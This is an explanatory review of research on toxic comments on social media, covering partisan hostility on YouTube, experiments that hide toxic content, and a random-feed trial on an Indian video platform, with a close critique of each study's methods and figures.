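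| Conservative to conservative | 11.11% toxic | 10.18% toxic |

In every comparison, people were more toxic towards opponents than towards their own side. The gap was smallest for liberals on right-leaning videos, at 1.9 percentage points, and largest for conservatives on right-leaning videos, at 7 points. Mistakes in predicting people's politics probably shrank these gaps, because some replies between allies would be counted as replies between opponents, and vice versa.

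Both sides were most toxic when replying to an opponent on their own side's videos, where most onlookers agreed with the person writing the insult. This doesn't fit neatly with the idea that contact between opponents causes toxicity, since the same two people should then be about as hostile on either side's videos. Visitors may hold back because they are outnumbered, or people on their own side's videos may feel freer to insult someone because others are likely to approve. Channel owners could also cause the difference by deleting visitors' insults and leaving those from fans.

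The comparison doesn't prove that meeting an opponent makes a person toxic. People choose whom to answer, and those who enjoy a fight may look for opponents. If a quarrelsome person writes 50 replies to opponents and a friendly person writes 50 to allies, opponents will receive more abuse even if neither person ever changes tone. A better comparison would use the same person's replies to both sides, preferably on the same video.

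*F*** You Biden* (2026) found a similar pattern on X, a text platform. Replies across party lines were more toxic in both directions, although the differences were small. Accounts labelled Republican sent 756,671 replies to the other party, nearly three times as many as accounts labelled Democratic. Democratic posts therefore attracted more toxic replies, although Republican posts were more toxic themselves. A politician can receive a lot of abuse because opponents are ruder or because more of them reply.

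There seem to be no comparable measurements for TikTok and Douyin. Ren and colleagues describe Douyin as prone to bandwagon attacks, in which a crowd turns on one target, and Bilibili as prone to attacks by cliques within fan communities. They give no counts, but their descriptions suggest that contact between a crowd and a single outsider may matter more on these platforms than contact between two equal camps.

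### Long and divided conversations

In *Persistent interaction patterns across social media platforms and over time*, Avalle, Di Marco and colleagues (2024) tested whether politically mixed discussions are more toxic. They analysed about 500 million comments, the oldest from 1989, posted on eight platforms. About 24 million were YouTube comments on news, climate change or vaccines, and 4% to 7% of these were toxic, depending on the topic.

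Avalle and colleagues found that longer conversations were more toxic in almost every dataset, and Cinelli and colleagues found the same on Italian YouTube. But when Avalle and colleagues divided long conversations into equal segments, toxicity stayed roughly level from beginning to end. Length itself therefore doesn't seem to make people ruder. Subjects that attract hundreds of comments may attract more hostile comments from the start.

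To measure how divided a conversation was, Avalle and colleagues scored participants from −1 (left) to +1 (right) based on the news outlets they had endorsed, for instance with likes. They calculated the standard deviation of these scores across the comments, which ranges from 0, when everyone has the same score, to 1, when half the comments come from people at −1 and half from people at +1. Longer conversations were both more divided and more toxic, which suggests that disagreement may cause the toxicity.

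But the researchers could estimate people's leanings only on Facebook, Twitter and Gab, so this part of the study doesn't cover YouTube. The correlation is also weaker evidence than it appears, because both measures rise with the length of the conversation. A stronger test would compare divided and one-sided conversations of the same length.

Gab is an exception because its users are mostly right-wing. About 13% of its comments were toxic, compared with 4% to 6% on Facebook, so an audience with similar politics isn't necessarily polite. Gab also had little moderation, which may explain the difference. Conversations with a wider range of positive and negative sentiment tended to be more toxic on Facebook and Twitter, but less toxic on Gab.

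### Videos that outgrow their audience

Some videos may attract hostility because they reach people they were not made for. In 2011 the 13-year-old singer Rebecca Black posted a music video on YouTube that her friends liked. It had about 4,000 views before it suddenly spread, and by June it had 3.2 million dislikes and fewer than half a million likes. *When the Filter Bubble Bursts* (Abisheva, Garcia and Schweitzer, 2016) uses her case to illustrate the idea that a video's first viewers tend to be the uploader's friends or people whose past viewing suggests they will like it, and that it reaches more critical viewers if it spreads further.

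This differs from the contact explanation because the newcomers don't need to belong to an opposing camp or meet anyone from the original audience. They may just think the song is bad. Recommendations could contribute without polarising anybody, by first keeping a video away from critics and then showing it to them.

Abisheva and colleagues tested the idea on 2.75 million YouTube videos that had been online for at least a year. They modelled dislikes as proportional to a power of likes and let the power change at one point. The best fit changed at 131 likes:

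- up to about 131 likes: dislikes ∝ likes^0.29
- above that: dislikes ∝ likes^0.93

In the lower range, a video with twice as many likes has about 22% more dislikes (2^0.29 ≈ 1.22). In the upper range, it has about 91% more (2^0.93 ≈ 1.91). Dislikes rise much faster with likes once a video has passed the threshold, as the explanation predicts. But both powers are below 1, so a video with 13,100 likes still typically has fewer dislikes per like than one with 1,310. Rebecca Black's experience was unusual even among popular videos.

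Abisheva and colleagues also compared different videos after their popularity had settled, so their data don't show whether individual videos attracted more dislikes as they became more popular. They acknowledge that audience size or the deletion of unpopular videos might explain the threshold, and that they could not separate the effects of recommendations from those of friends. Dislikes are also an imperfect measure of toxic comments, because people can dislike a video without writing an insult.

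The explanation fits the order of the Bilibili clusters, in which the most viewed videos had the highest average toxicity. It also fits the difference in likes between the least toxic cluster, 7, and the most toxic, 3. Viewers of cluster 7 liked videos more than twice as often per view, as one would expect from a small, loyal audience. But cluster 2 also had a small audience, and its viewers liked videos less often than viewers of cluster 3 did. Total views are also a poor measure of whether a video has outgrown its usual audience. A video with 300,000 views may be ordinary for a famous channel or a surprise hit for a student with 500 followers. The most scandalous moments of the show could also have attracted both more viewers and more insults.

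If outsiders bring hostility, toxic comments should arrive later than friendly ones, but the evidence is mixed. Cinelli and colleagues found that on reliable Italian channels, acceptable comments came soonest, after about 125 hours on average, while offensive ones took about 136. On questionable channels the order was reversed. Violent comments arrived after about 42 hours and acceptable ones after 66, which suggests that the early audience was angrier than the later one.

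Avalle and colleagues found that toxicity was usually higher when commenting was at its busiest than just before. A rush of outsiders could explain this, but so could regular viewers reacting to a scandal or copying each other. More popular videos also don't always draw a larger share of comments from political opponents. In Wu and Resnick's data, liberals' share of comments on right-leaning videos was larger when the videos had more views, but conservatives' share on left-leaning videos was smaller.

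Evidence on individual outsiders comes from text platforms. In *The Structure of Toxic Conversations on Twitter*, Saveski, Roy and Roy (2021) studied 1.18 million conversations prompted by tweets from or about news outlets and candidates in the 2018 US midterm elections. Toxic replies came more often from people who had no connection to the person they answered and few contacts in common. *User Engagement and the Toxicity of Tweets* (2022) concludes that more visible conversations are more likely to include toxic replies. Both results fit the idea that reaching strangers brings hostility, but some of those strangers were presumably political opponents.

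### Whether bubbles prepare hostility that contact releases

The bubble explanation could still hold if people become hostile in one place and show it in another. Someone might spend months watching videos that describe liberals as traitors without writing a comment, then lash out at a liberal under a news clip. Hanscom and colleagues similarly propose that filter bubbles and misinformation increase polarisation within a group, and that toxicity then "spews outwards" at people outside it. They acknowledge that researchers have only begun to study the effect of filter bubbles on toxicity. They cite the Twitter study by Saveski and colleagues as support, but its finding about strangers doesn't show that those strangers were opponents or that anyone had been in a bubble.

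This combined explanation predicts, as the contact explanation does, that toxic comments will be most common between opponents. To tell them apart, researchers need to compare people with different feeds in the same situation. The invented figures below show the percentage of toxic comments that each explanation might predict:

| Viewer's feed | Who she is talking to | Bubble alone | Contact alone | Bubble prepares, contact releases |
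|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | Allies | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Mixed | Opponents | 5% | 10% | 10% |
| One-sided | Allies | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| One-sided | Opponents | 10% | 10% | 15% |

The contact and combined explanations differ only in the last row. The YouTube studies compare allies with opponents but have no data on what kind of feed each commenter had, so they can't show whether a one-sided feed makes contact between opponents more toxic.

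The closest test comes from Reddit, a text platform with separate discussion boards. In *Non-Polar Opposites*, Efstratiou, Blackburn and colleagues (2022) analysed 421 million comments from 918 political boards between 2006 and 2019. They combined boards with similar users into 16 communities and identified each user's home community. They checked whether people who wrote a larger share of their comments in their home community were more toxic in other communities.

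For some pairs of communities, people who were more committed to their home community were up to 2.5 times as likely to be toxic when they visited the other. For other pairs they were less likely to be, in one case by a factor of nearly 70, although Efstratiou and colleagues warn that moderators may have caused this by removing toxic comments. The most common relationship between communities was indifference. Hostile or polarising relationships were more common between communities on the same side of politics (6% of relationships) than between opposing ones (2%), mainly because communities on the same side attacked their shared opponents together.

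Time in a like-minded community therefore doesn't reliably make people hostile to outsiders, though it may for some groups. The study measured where people wrote, not what they read or what an algorithm recommended. Someone who comments only on a socialist board may read conservative ones every day. People may also have been hostile before they chose to spend more time in one community.

A similar study on YouTube could ask volunteers for their viewing and comment histories. Researchers would measure how one-sided each person's recommended viewing was in one month, for example March, and how toxic her replies to allies and opponents were in April. They would need to collect the replies quickly, before moderators removed any. If the combined explanation is right, the difference in toxicity between her replies to opponents and to allies should grow after her feed narrows. Even that wouldn't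 prove that the narrower feed caused the change, because an event such as an election could make her both watch more partisan videos and become angrier.

Random assignment would solve that problem. Researchers could give half the volunteers one-sided recommendations and the other half mixed ones for several weeks, then show everyone the same video with the same comment from a political opponent. A second version of the test, with a comment from an ally, would show whether the feed had made people ruder in general or only towards opponents. If each person wrote one reply, the researchers would need about 700 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 15% in the share of replies to opponents that were toxic. For a rise from 10% to 11%, they would need nearly 15,000.

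## Whether toxic speech spreads and earns attention

Comment sections may also produce hostility themselves, whoever takes part. One claim is that toxicity is contagious, so people who read insults write more of them. Another is that toxic content holds attention, so ranking systems that reward engagement may promote it. If both are true, a few hostile comments could multiply without any filter bubble.

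People inside the industry have also said that toxic speech earns attention. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) cites a 2018 note by Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, who observed that engagement with a post rises on average as the post gets closer to breaking the rules, even when people say afterwards that they disliked it. This is a correlation, and posts that come close to breaking the rules may also differ from others in subject or author. To find out whether toxicity itself raises engagement, researchers have to change how much of it people see.

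### Early experiments on contagion

Justin Cheng and colleagues (2017), in *Anyone Can Become a Troll*, gave 667 people either an easy quiz or a very hard one, to put them in a good or bad mood. The participants then commented on a political article, below which the researchers had placed either neutral or hostile comments. When people were in a good mood and saw neutral comments, 35% of the comments they wrote contained trolling, such as swearing or personal attacks. A bad mood or hostile earlier comments alone raised the figure to just under half, and the two together raised it to 68%.

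In 2021 Jin Woo Kim and colleagues also found contagion in a survey experiment, in which people who saw uncivil comments wrote more toxic ones themselves. Both studies randomly assigned what people read, unlike the danmaku studies. But participants in such experiments comment because a researcher has asked them to, whereas most people who read an insult on a real platform scroll past it. The researchers also measure the effect within minutes.

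### Hiding toxic text for six weeks

Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, tested both claims on real platforms. In July 2022 they recruited 742 people, mostly through Twitter advertisements, to install a browser extension on their computers. It recorded their activity for two weeks. For the next six weeks it hid toxic text on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from 391 randomly chosen users, while the other 351 saw everything.

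The extension scored each post, comment and reply with Detoxify and hid those above 0.3, a low threshold meant to catch text that three in ten people would call toxic. This usually took less than half a second, and the content below moved up to fill the gap. The recruitment material did not mention toxicity. The extension hid 6.6% of the content the platforms served, which lowered the content's average toxicity score by 73%.

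These are the effects in the January 2025 draft:

| | Facebook | Twitter | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of content hidden | 4.9% | 7.2% | 6.3% |
| Active time per day | −1.3 minutes (−9%) | No significant change | −0.6 minutes (−7%) |
| Engagement index, in standard deviations | −0.063 | −0.030 | −0.015 |
| Advertisements per day | −27% | −6% | Not measured |
| Toxicity of users' own text | −30% | −25% | No significant change |

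The extension never hid what users wrote themselves, so the falls in the last row reflect changes in their own behaviour. They are also smaller than the fall in what users saw. Exposure to toxicity fell by 73%, while the toxicity of what users wrote fell by 25%. If the effect is proportional, removing all exposure would reduce the toxicity users write by about a third (0.25/0.73 ≈ 0.34) and leave the other two-thirds.

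The same estimate gives a rough idea of what would happen if a platform hid half of all toxic text from everyone. Set the usual amount of toxic writing at 1 and call the new amount T. Users would then see half of T, so

T = 0.66 + 0.34 × 0.5T

which gives T ≈ 0.80. Toxic writing would fall by about 20%, compared with 17% if people reacted only to the initial cut and not to each other's improved behaviour. Contagion of this strength adds to hostility without making it grow indefinitely.

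"Contagion" could mean that users copy the tone around them or that they retaliate. If they retaliate, hiding an insult also removes the reason for an angry reply. To see whether weeks of exposure had made insults seem normal, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues asked users at the end of the study to rate how toxic seven posts were. The ratings did not differ significantly between the groups, but only about half of the users answered. Retaliation would fit the YouTube data, in which replies were more toxic between political opponents than between allies.

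### How much attention toxicity holds

Hiding toxic text lowered an index of engagement by 0.054 standard deviations across the three platforms, which would move a typical user from the 50th percentile to about the 48th. The index combines measures such as time spent, content seen, reactions, posts and clicks on advertisements. Users lost interest in comments in particular, opening the comments under a post 24% less often on Facebook and 13% less often on Twitter.

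Platforms have a financial reason to care about even a small fall in use. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues estimate from typical advertising prices that Facebook and Twitter lost about $440 in total from the users in the experiment. Users also spent 1.8 more minutes a day on 38 other sites, mainly other social media such as Reddit. This offset much of the time they stopped spending on the three platforms, so a company that reduces toxicity may lose users to competitors that don't.

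The evidence on engagement is weaker than the evidence on contagion. The engagement index that Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues used was not the one they had registered before the experiment. The registered index fell by only 0.032 standard deviations. The engagement result also depends on how the uncertainty is calculated. Under a method that treats all of one person's days as related, the effect on overall engagement was significant only at the 10% level, and among individual platforms only Facebook's effect remained significant at the 5% level. The contagion results for Facebook and Twitter passed the same check. The researchers revised the paper in May 2026, and the new abstract keeps both main conclusions.

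The experiment also had no comparison group in which the extension hid random content. Engagement may have fallen partly because hiding any content disrupts the platform's optimised feed. The researchers reply that the mix of topics hardly changed, and that cutting like-minded content on Facebook in 2020 did not reduce the time people spent there.

The platforms had no data on what the extension hid, and they kept offering both groups equally toxic content. This makes the comparison cleaner, but the experiment doesn't show how the ranking system would respond. If a platform hid toxic comments itself, its ranking system would adjust to users' new behaviour over time and might find other content that held their attention just as well.

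Two experiments from 2026 suggest that platforms can change what feeds show without losing users' interest. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Chhabra, De and Duskin, 2026) tested alternative rankings on Facebook, X and Reddit and reports less polarisation without a loss of engagement. Northwestern University (2026) reports that a more diverse feed reduced exposure to toxic content while people enjoyed the platform as much as before. Both experiments changed the whole feed, so they don't contradict the finding that toxic text holds some attention, but they suggest that other content can replace that text.

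### What the experiment found on YouTube

On YouTube, the extension hid comments but not videos. Users spent 0.6 fewer minutes a day on the site and made 0.9 fewer visits a day, from an average of about four. They also saw 11% fewer comments, but this may be only because some were hidden, since YouTube's comment sections are finite and hidden comments aren't replaced. When the researchers included hidden comments in the count, the fall was no longer significant. Likes and posts, if anything, rose slightly.

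The fall in YouTube's engagement index was very small. It was no longer statistically significant when the researchers included people who had stopped using the extension up to two weeks early, or when they allowed for correlation between the same person's results on different days. The experiment therefore provides only weak evidence that toxic comments keep people on YouTube.

The result on contagion is inconclusive. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found no significant effect on the toxicity of users' own YouTube comments and suggest that watching videos interrupts the link between reading and writing. But the estimated fall in toxicity was 0.037 points from an average of 0.081, or 46%, proportionally larger than on the other platforms. The estimate is also very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval running from a fall of about 0.11 to a rise of about 0.03. Most people rarely comment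 on YouTube, so it relies on only 1,341 days on which somebody commented.

Detecting a 25% fall on YouTube, like the one on Twitter, would take about 24 times as many days with comments as the experiment had, or roughly 32,000. A fall of that size is 0.02 points, and an 80% chance of a significant result would require a standard error of about 0.007. The experiment's standard error was 0.035, and standard errors shrink with the square root of the amount of data.

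### No change on Nextdoor

Two much larger trials found neither contagion nor an effect on engagement. Each involved 100,000 users of Nextdoor, a text platform where people talk to their neighbours under their real names. In the first, in 2022, Nextdoor filtered offensive comments only after another member had reported them. Many people had read them by then, so views of such comments fell by just 12%. In the second, which began in November 2023, Nextdoor scored posts and comments with Perspective as soon as people wrote them and hid those that scored 0.7 or higher.

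The second filter cut views of offensive posts by 95%, but Grüning and Katsaros found no significant change in how often people visited, how much they read or wrote, or how many offensive posts and comments they wrote. The researchers see this partly as good news for platforms, which can apparently hide offensive content without losing users.

However, only about one in 1,700 posts that people viewed was offensive by this standard, and about one in 400 comments, so there was little to hide. The browser extension, which used a lower threshold and ran on more hostile platforms, hid about one item in 15. It therefore changed feeds more, even though it removed a smaller share of the content it targeted.

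The trials were also less able to detect contagion than their size suggests. They could reliably detect effects of about 0.02 standard deviations. But few people on Nextdoor write offensive comments, so for that measure an effect that size is a change of around half the average. The second trial could easily have missed a drop of a quarter in offensive comments.

### Why people click on things they dislike

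Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues ran a second experiment to find out why toxicity attracts attention. They told 4,120 American adults that they were recruiting people to transcribe social media posts. Each participant transcribed two practice posts. The second was randomly chosen from a sentence expressing hatred of Black people, the same sentence about Mondays, a crude insult, and a polite sentence telling the reader he was misguided.

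Participants could click to see three comments under the post, which was unpaid and took a little time. Those who had seen a toxic post were 6.1 percentage points more likely to click, an 18% increase on the average of 34%. The effect was 9.4 points for the hateful post and a statistically insignificant 2.8 points for the crude one. Curiosity about how others had responded is a plausible reason. However, the experiment used only one post of each kind, and the hateful post, which was openly racist, was also more surprising than the crude one, which complained about Mondays.

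The researchers then asked participants how much money they would want for transcribing 100 similar posts. If people clicked because they enjoyed toxic posts, they should have been willing to do the job for less. Those who had seen the hateful post asked for $0.62 more, on an average of about $13.60. This difference was no longer significant when the researchers left out a pilot study, so it is only suggestive. The crude insult did not change how much participants asked for. Participants rated posts in the hateful condition as less entertaining, and posts in the crude condition as more entertaining, than those in their respective control conditions.

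Engagement can therefore rise while welfare falls. In a hypothetical example, a woman spends 20 minutes on a platform and gets 20 units of enjoyment from it. A hateful comment then reduces her enjoyment by 6 units. Having already seen it, she stays another ten minutes to argue, which gives her 2 units of satisfaction. She ends up with 16 units instead of 20, but the platform has shown her advertisements for ten more minutes.

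Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and Stalinski (2024), in *A Model of Harmful Yet Engaging Content on Social Media*, work out when a platform profits from harmful content. A company funded by advertising can gain by showing it if it makes people stay longer. In their model, harmful content lowers what people will pay for a subscription, so a company that charges for subscriptions has no such incentive unless users value the platform because others are on it.

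### When filtering made people feel worse

Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) found in *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* that people were worse off without toxic content. A browser extension hid posts and comments with Perspective scores above 0.33 on Facebook, X and Reddit for six weeks. One round coincided with the 2024 US election campaign, and another took place in the summer of 2025. The main analysis covers 664 people.

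Filtering reduced toxic content from nearly 8% of what people saw to almost nothing. Symptoms of anxiety and depression among people whose content was filtered rose by 0.15 standard deviations compared with the control group. This was 0.7 points on a standard 21-point anxiety questionnaire and 1.0 points on a standard 27-point depression questionnaire. The share of people with at least moderate symptoms of either rose by 12.1 percentage points, from about 31% at the start.

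Unlike in the earlier experiment, the extension hid a similar amount of content at random for some people in the control group. Their symptoms did not change significantly, so disruption of the feed is an unlikely explanation. More than half of the 1,394 people who enrolled were not included in the main analysis, but dropping out was unrelated to whether the extension filtered toxic content for them.

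Loneliness may be the reason, as it rose by 0.34 standard deviations in the filtered group. That estimate comes only from the second round, and pooling it with a later survey of the first round gives 0.21. People also learn from hostile posts what their friends and political allies care about, and filtering removes that information. Depending on the platform, 37% to 48% of the toxic political posts in partisans' feeds favoured the reader's own party, and only 9% to 15% favoured the other. Much of the toxicity removed was abuse of the reader's opponents, similar to the insults YouTube commenters aim at absent targets.

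The effect was larger for people who saw more posts from friends and other ordinary users than from celebrities or organisations, and close to zero for people who mostly used Reddit, where users gather around topics. These comparisons are only descriptive, because the researchers did not randomly assign people to platforms or friends. YouTube comments mostly come from strangers, so filtering them might have little effect on loneliness, but nobody appears to have tested this. The study doesn't report engagement, so it can't show whether the same people used the platforms less and felt worse.

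### Comments that oppose a post

Disagreement can also attract attention when nobody is rude. Donati and Song (2026), in *Social Media Comments*, showed about a million Facebook users ads from Color of Change, an American racial justice organisation. Each ad had no visible comments, two supportive comments, two opposing comments, or one of each. Real users had written the comments, and the researchers hid new ones to stop the discussions from developing differently.

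Compared with no comments, opposing comments on a post raised the rate of reactions, comments and shares by about 45% and clicks on the link by 15%. Supportive comments had little effect. In a separate experiment with about 5,000 people, both kinds of comment made people look at the post for almost 30 seconds longer. The opposing comments also made the post less persuasive, shifting attitudes in a less progressive direction and cutting donations to the organisation by 7.5%.

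Donati and Song varied the stance of the comments, not their toxicity. In an earlier phase of the study, comments from conservative areas were more often offensive, so opposing comments may also have been ruder, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of rudeness from that of opposition. Opposing comments increased engagement mainly in conservative areas, where many readers probably agreed with them. Some of the extra reactions may therefore have come from people pleased to find allies under a post they disliked, rather than from quarrels.

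### From text feeds to video

Users of Facebook and X often come across toxic posts in the feed itself, whereas YouTube users come mainly for the videos and can ignore the comments. This probably weakens the effect of toxic comments on engagement, which is consistent with the small falls in engagement that Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues measured on YouTube when their extension hid such comments. A presenter who spends 20 minutes insulting a politician may hold attention much better than the comments underneath, but the experiment can't show this because the extension could not hide hostility in the videos themselves.

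Contagion seems more likely to carry over to video platforms, at least among people who read the comments. People commenting on a YouTube video can copy or answer an insult much as they would on Facebook. Toxic danmaku may be more contagious because they are harder to avoid, but no published experiment seems to have tested this by hiding them from randomly chosen viewers.

Kuaishou ranks videos partly by how long it expects viewers to spend in the comments, so a clip that makes people curious about the reactions could rank higher. The transcription experiment suggests that hateful content can make people curious in this way. But its participants were looking at a single written post with nothing else to do, whereas a viewer on Kuaishou can swipe to the next video.

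None of these experiments measured whether toxic comments raise a video's ranking score or its number of viewers. Donati and Song prevented Facebook's advertising system from favouring the versions that drew more reactions, and the browser extensions worked without the platforms' knowledge. The closest field experiment on a TikTok-like feed, *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025), changed the personalisation instead of the comments.

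## What happens to toxic content when personalisation is switched off

In 2023 an Indian platform replaced the personalised feeds of 2 million users with random posts. The economist Aarushi Kalra ran the experiment with the company and describes the results in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*. On average, users with the random feed saw 27% fewer toxic posts, but about half of that fall came from using the app less. They also shared a larger proportion of the toxic posts they saw.

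### A month of random posts

Kalra calls the platform TipTop, a pseudonym. It has about 200 million monthly users and grew quickly after India banned TikTok in 2020. Its main feed mixes images, text and videos, nearly all from influencers, and most users post nothing themselves. Religious posts are the most popular and political posts the least. "Good morning" greetings are another large category. Sharing a post sends it to WhatsApp, so many people use TipTop to find things to forward to friends and family.

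The experiment began on 10 February 2023. TipTop gave a random 1% of its users the new feed and kept about 6 million others on the personalised one. Users had agreed to such tests in the terms of service but didn't know they were in one. Kalra analysed the 231,814 users who used the app in Hindi and had viewed at least 200 posts in December 2022. The experiment ran until the end of 2023, but her main results cover the first month.

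The recommendation system describes each user's tastes as a list of numbers and looks for posts that match. For the random feed, it drew a new list close to the average user's every day, so the feed was not an even sample of everything on TipTop. The posts in the random feed also had fewer than half as many views as those in the personalised feeds. People may therefore have lost interest partly because the posts were worse, not only because they didn't suit individual tastes.

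Kalra extracted the Hindi text from about 20 million posts, scored it with Perspective, and counted anything above 0.2 as toxic. A post accusing a man with a Muslim name of selling pilgrims tea made with urine scored 0.48. A post saying that anyone who stays silent while his religion is attacked is already dead scored 0.17, so it counted as non-toxic. The 0.2 threshold had an F1 score of 0.39 against labels by Hindi-reading students (F1 combines precision and recall, and its maximum is 1). A threshold of 0.3 scored 0.46, but Kalra chose 0.2 because it caught more of the truly toxic posts.

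Her main concern was hatred of India's Muslim minority. Perspective doesn't identify whom a post attacks, so she repeated the analysis on posts that TipTop classed as political, where most of the toxic ones are anti-Muslim. There too, toxic views and shares fell most among people whose feeds had been the most toxic. The main results, however, cover toxic posts of every kind:

| Average per user in the first month | Personalised feed | Random feed | Change |
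|---|---|---|---|
| Hours on the app | 7.1 | 4.6 | −35% |
| Posts viewed | 247 | 211 | −14% |
| Toxic posts viewed | 18.8 | 13.8 | −27% |
| Posts shared | 18.4 | 12.0 | −35% |
| Toxic posts shared | 0.47 | 0.38 | −20% |
| Chance of sharing a toxic post once seen | 4.0% | 4.7% | +18% |

The last row averages each person's own rate. Dividing all toxic shares by all toxic views gives a smaller rise, from 2.5% to 2.8%, or about 10%. Kalra interprets the rise as people seeking out the posts they like. People did search more, but search accounted for only 0.01% of the posts they viewed and 0.004% of those they shared, so it can't explain much of the rise. Another possible explanation is that someone who forwards one hostile joke a week can still find one when the feed shows fewer. Whatever the reason, toxic posts kept more of their appeal than the rest of the feed, since people shared 35% fewer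 posts overall but only 20% fewer toxic ones.

### Less use or a cleaner mix

The number of toxic posts people see depends on how much they view and on the mix:

toxic posts viewed = posts viewed × toxic proportion

People saw 18.8 toxic posts on the personalised feed (247 posts × 7.6%) and 13.8 on the random feed (211 × 6.5%). If they had viewed 211 posts with the personalised feed's toxic share, they would have seen 16.1 toxic ones. Viewing fewer posts therefore removes 2.7 toxic posts, and the lower toxic share removes another 2.3. Calculating the effect of the toxic share first swaps these two figures, so each accounts for about half of the fall. If people had viewed as many posts on the random feed as on the personalised one, they would have seen about 14% fewer toxic posts instead of 27%.

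The fall in the proportion of toxic posts also depends on the threshold. For the average user, the proportion of posts scoring above 0.2 was 6.8% in the random feed, down from 7.4%, and the proportion above 0.3 fell from 3.0% to 2.9%. But the proportion above 0.4, which are the posts Perspective rated most likely to be toxic, rose slightly from 0.30% to 0.33%.

The averages conceal opposite effects on different people. Kalra divided users into five groups by how toxic their feeds had been in December 2022. Each cell shows the figure for the personalised feed and then for the random one:

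| Toxicity of earlier feed | Posts viewed | Toxic posts viewed | Toxic posts shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 227 → 228 | 9.6 → 12.9 | 0.33 → 0.34 |
| Second | 272 → 257 | 15.0 → 15.8 | 0.46 → 0.42 |
| Middle | 305 → 252 | 21.2 → 16.2 | 0.58 → 0.49 |
| Fourth | 325 → 279 | 28.0 → 18.8 | 0.70 → 0.51 |
| Highest fifth | 329 → 252 | 37.6 → 19.0 | 0.72 → 0.48 |

With a random feed, the heaviest viewers of toxic posts saw 49% fewer of them than they would have with a personalised feed, while the lightest viewers saw about three more. A random feed moves everyone towards the average, which is worse for people whose personalised feeds were less toxic than average.

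Kalra has since retitled the paper. According to the abstract of a talk on the new version, the Oxford Internet Institute's *Algorithmic Drivers of Online Behaviour* (2026), the 27% fall is "mainly due to reduced platform usage" by people with more interest in toxic posts. The 2025 figures support only part of this. The fifth of users most interested in toxic posts account for nearly two-thirds of the net fall. But the number of posts they viewed fell by 23% and the toxic proportion of those posts fell by 34%, so the lower proportion accounts for about three-fifths of the fall in toxic posts they viewed. The new version may use different data. In April 2026 Kalra still listed it as a working paper.

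Any company considering such a feed, and any government that wants to require one, would care that people use the platform less. Kalra estimates that giving the feed to everyone would cost TipTop about 4 million rupees in advertising revenue in the first month. That is only about $48,000, because TipTop charges very little for advertisements. The company would probably worry more about losing a third of its users' time.

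### A model of taste and influence

Kalra built a model to separate people's taste for toxic posts from the influence of their feed. Let p be the proportion of a woman's shares that would be toxic if she followed only her own taste, and q the toxic proportion of her feed. In the model, she treats the feed as a guide to what people like her find acceptable. The toxic proportion of her shares is then

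s = q^θ × p^(1−θ)

where θ is the influence of the feed. If θ is 0, she ignores the feed, and if it is 1, her shares match it.

The platform is designed to maximise the number of posts she views, and she views most when the feed matches her taste. The algorithm therefore sets q equal to p, so her feed before the experiment reveals her taste. The random feed then gives everybody roughly the same q. If θ is high, people whose feeds had been very toxic would start to share like the average user, but if θ is 0, the toxic proportion of their shares would not change. Kalra estimates θ by measuring how much more sharing changed among people whose earlier feeds were more toxic.

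Her estimate is 0.16 (95% confidence interval about 0.04 to 0.27), so reducing the toxic proportion of a feed by 1% would reduce the toxic proportion of shares by 0.16%. If a user's taste and feed are both 10% toxic and the feed drops to 5%, the toxic proportion of their shares drops by about a tenth, to 0.05^0.16 × 0.10^0.84, or about 9%.

This is much less than the experiment's raw figures suggest. Toxic views fell by 27% and toxic shares by 20%, but these figures count posts, so they also reflect people using the app less and sharing less of everything. In the model, that accounts for about 55% of the fall in toxic shares.

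The estimate of 0.16 is less secure than its confidence interval implies. Kalra estimated the relationship in percentage points, because many people shared no toxic posts and zero has no logarithm, and then treated the result as a percentage change. The two are equal only if toxic posts originally made up the same proportion of what people shared as of what they saw. In the control group, they made up 7.6% of views but only 2.6% of shares. A fall of one point in views is then a 13% cut, and a fall of 0.16 points in shares is a 6% cut, so 1% less exposure would mean nearly 0.5% less toxic sharing. The averages she reports for December 2022 are closer together, at 2.7% of views and 2.2% of shares, and give about 0.2%. The feed's influence could therefore be modest or fairly large, depending on which averages are right.

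Kalra also used the model to simulate partly random feeds. With 60% random posts, toxic sharing by the heaviest viewers fell mainly because a smaller proportion of their shares was toxic, while with 80% or more it fell mainly because they used the app less. A partly random feed could therefore keep more users. But a real system would also adapt to how people reacted to the new mix, and *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* identifies the omission of this adaptation as a general gap in such evaluations.

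### Whether taste matters more than the algorithm

Toxic sharing fell less than toxic viewing, and political attitudes did not change, so Kalra concludes that people's existing tastes largely determine what they share. However, the table of five groups shows that the feed mattered too. The heaviest viewers shared 2.2 times as many toxic posts as the lightest with personalised feeds and 1.4 times as many with random feeds, although this drop is partly because the heaviest viewers shared fewer posts of any kind.

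A month may be too short for tastes to change, but the survey of attitudes took place after the full experiment, which lasted nearly eleven months. Among 8,387 people, those who had received the random feed answered much like the rest, and Kalra could rule out differences of five percentage points or more. But the answers she reports concern a wealth tax, redistribution and affirmative action, and someone's view of a wealth tax could stay the same while their feelings about Muslims changed.

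People who left the app are a smaller problem than they first appear. About 3.6% of those with the random feed left in the first month, compared with 3.0% of the control group, and Kalra kept them in the comparison by counting their later views as zero. She also calculated how far the results could shift if those who left differed from those who stayed. The resulting ranges are wide, although she describes them as tight. For the heaviest viewers, the range runs from 20 to 248 fewer toxic posts, and a drop of 248 is impossible because they would otherwise have seen only 38.

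A more serious difficulty is that heavy viewers of toxic posts who had received the random feed reported spending more time on other video apps, although the evidence is borderline (p = 0.06). If they found similar posts there, their total exposure fell by less than TipTop's records show. Their tastes and attitudes would then probably have changed little, even if feeds do influence people.

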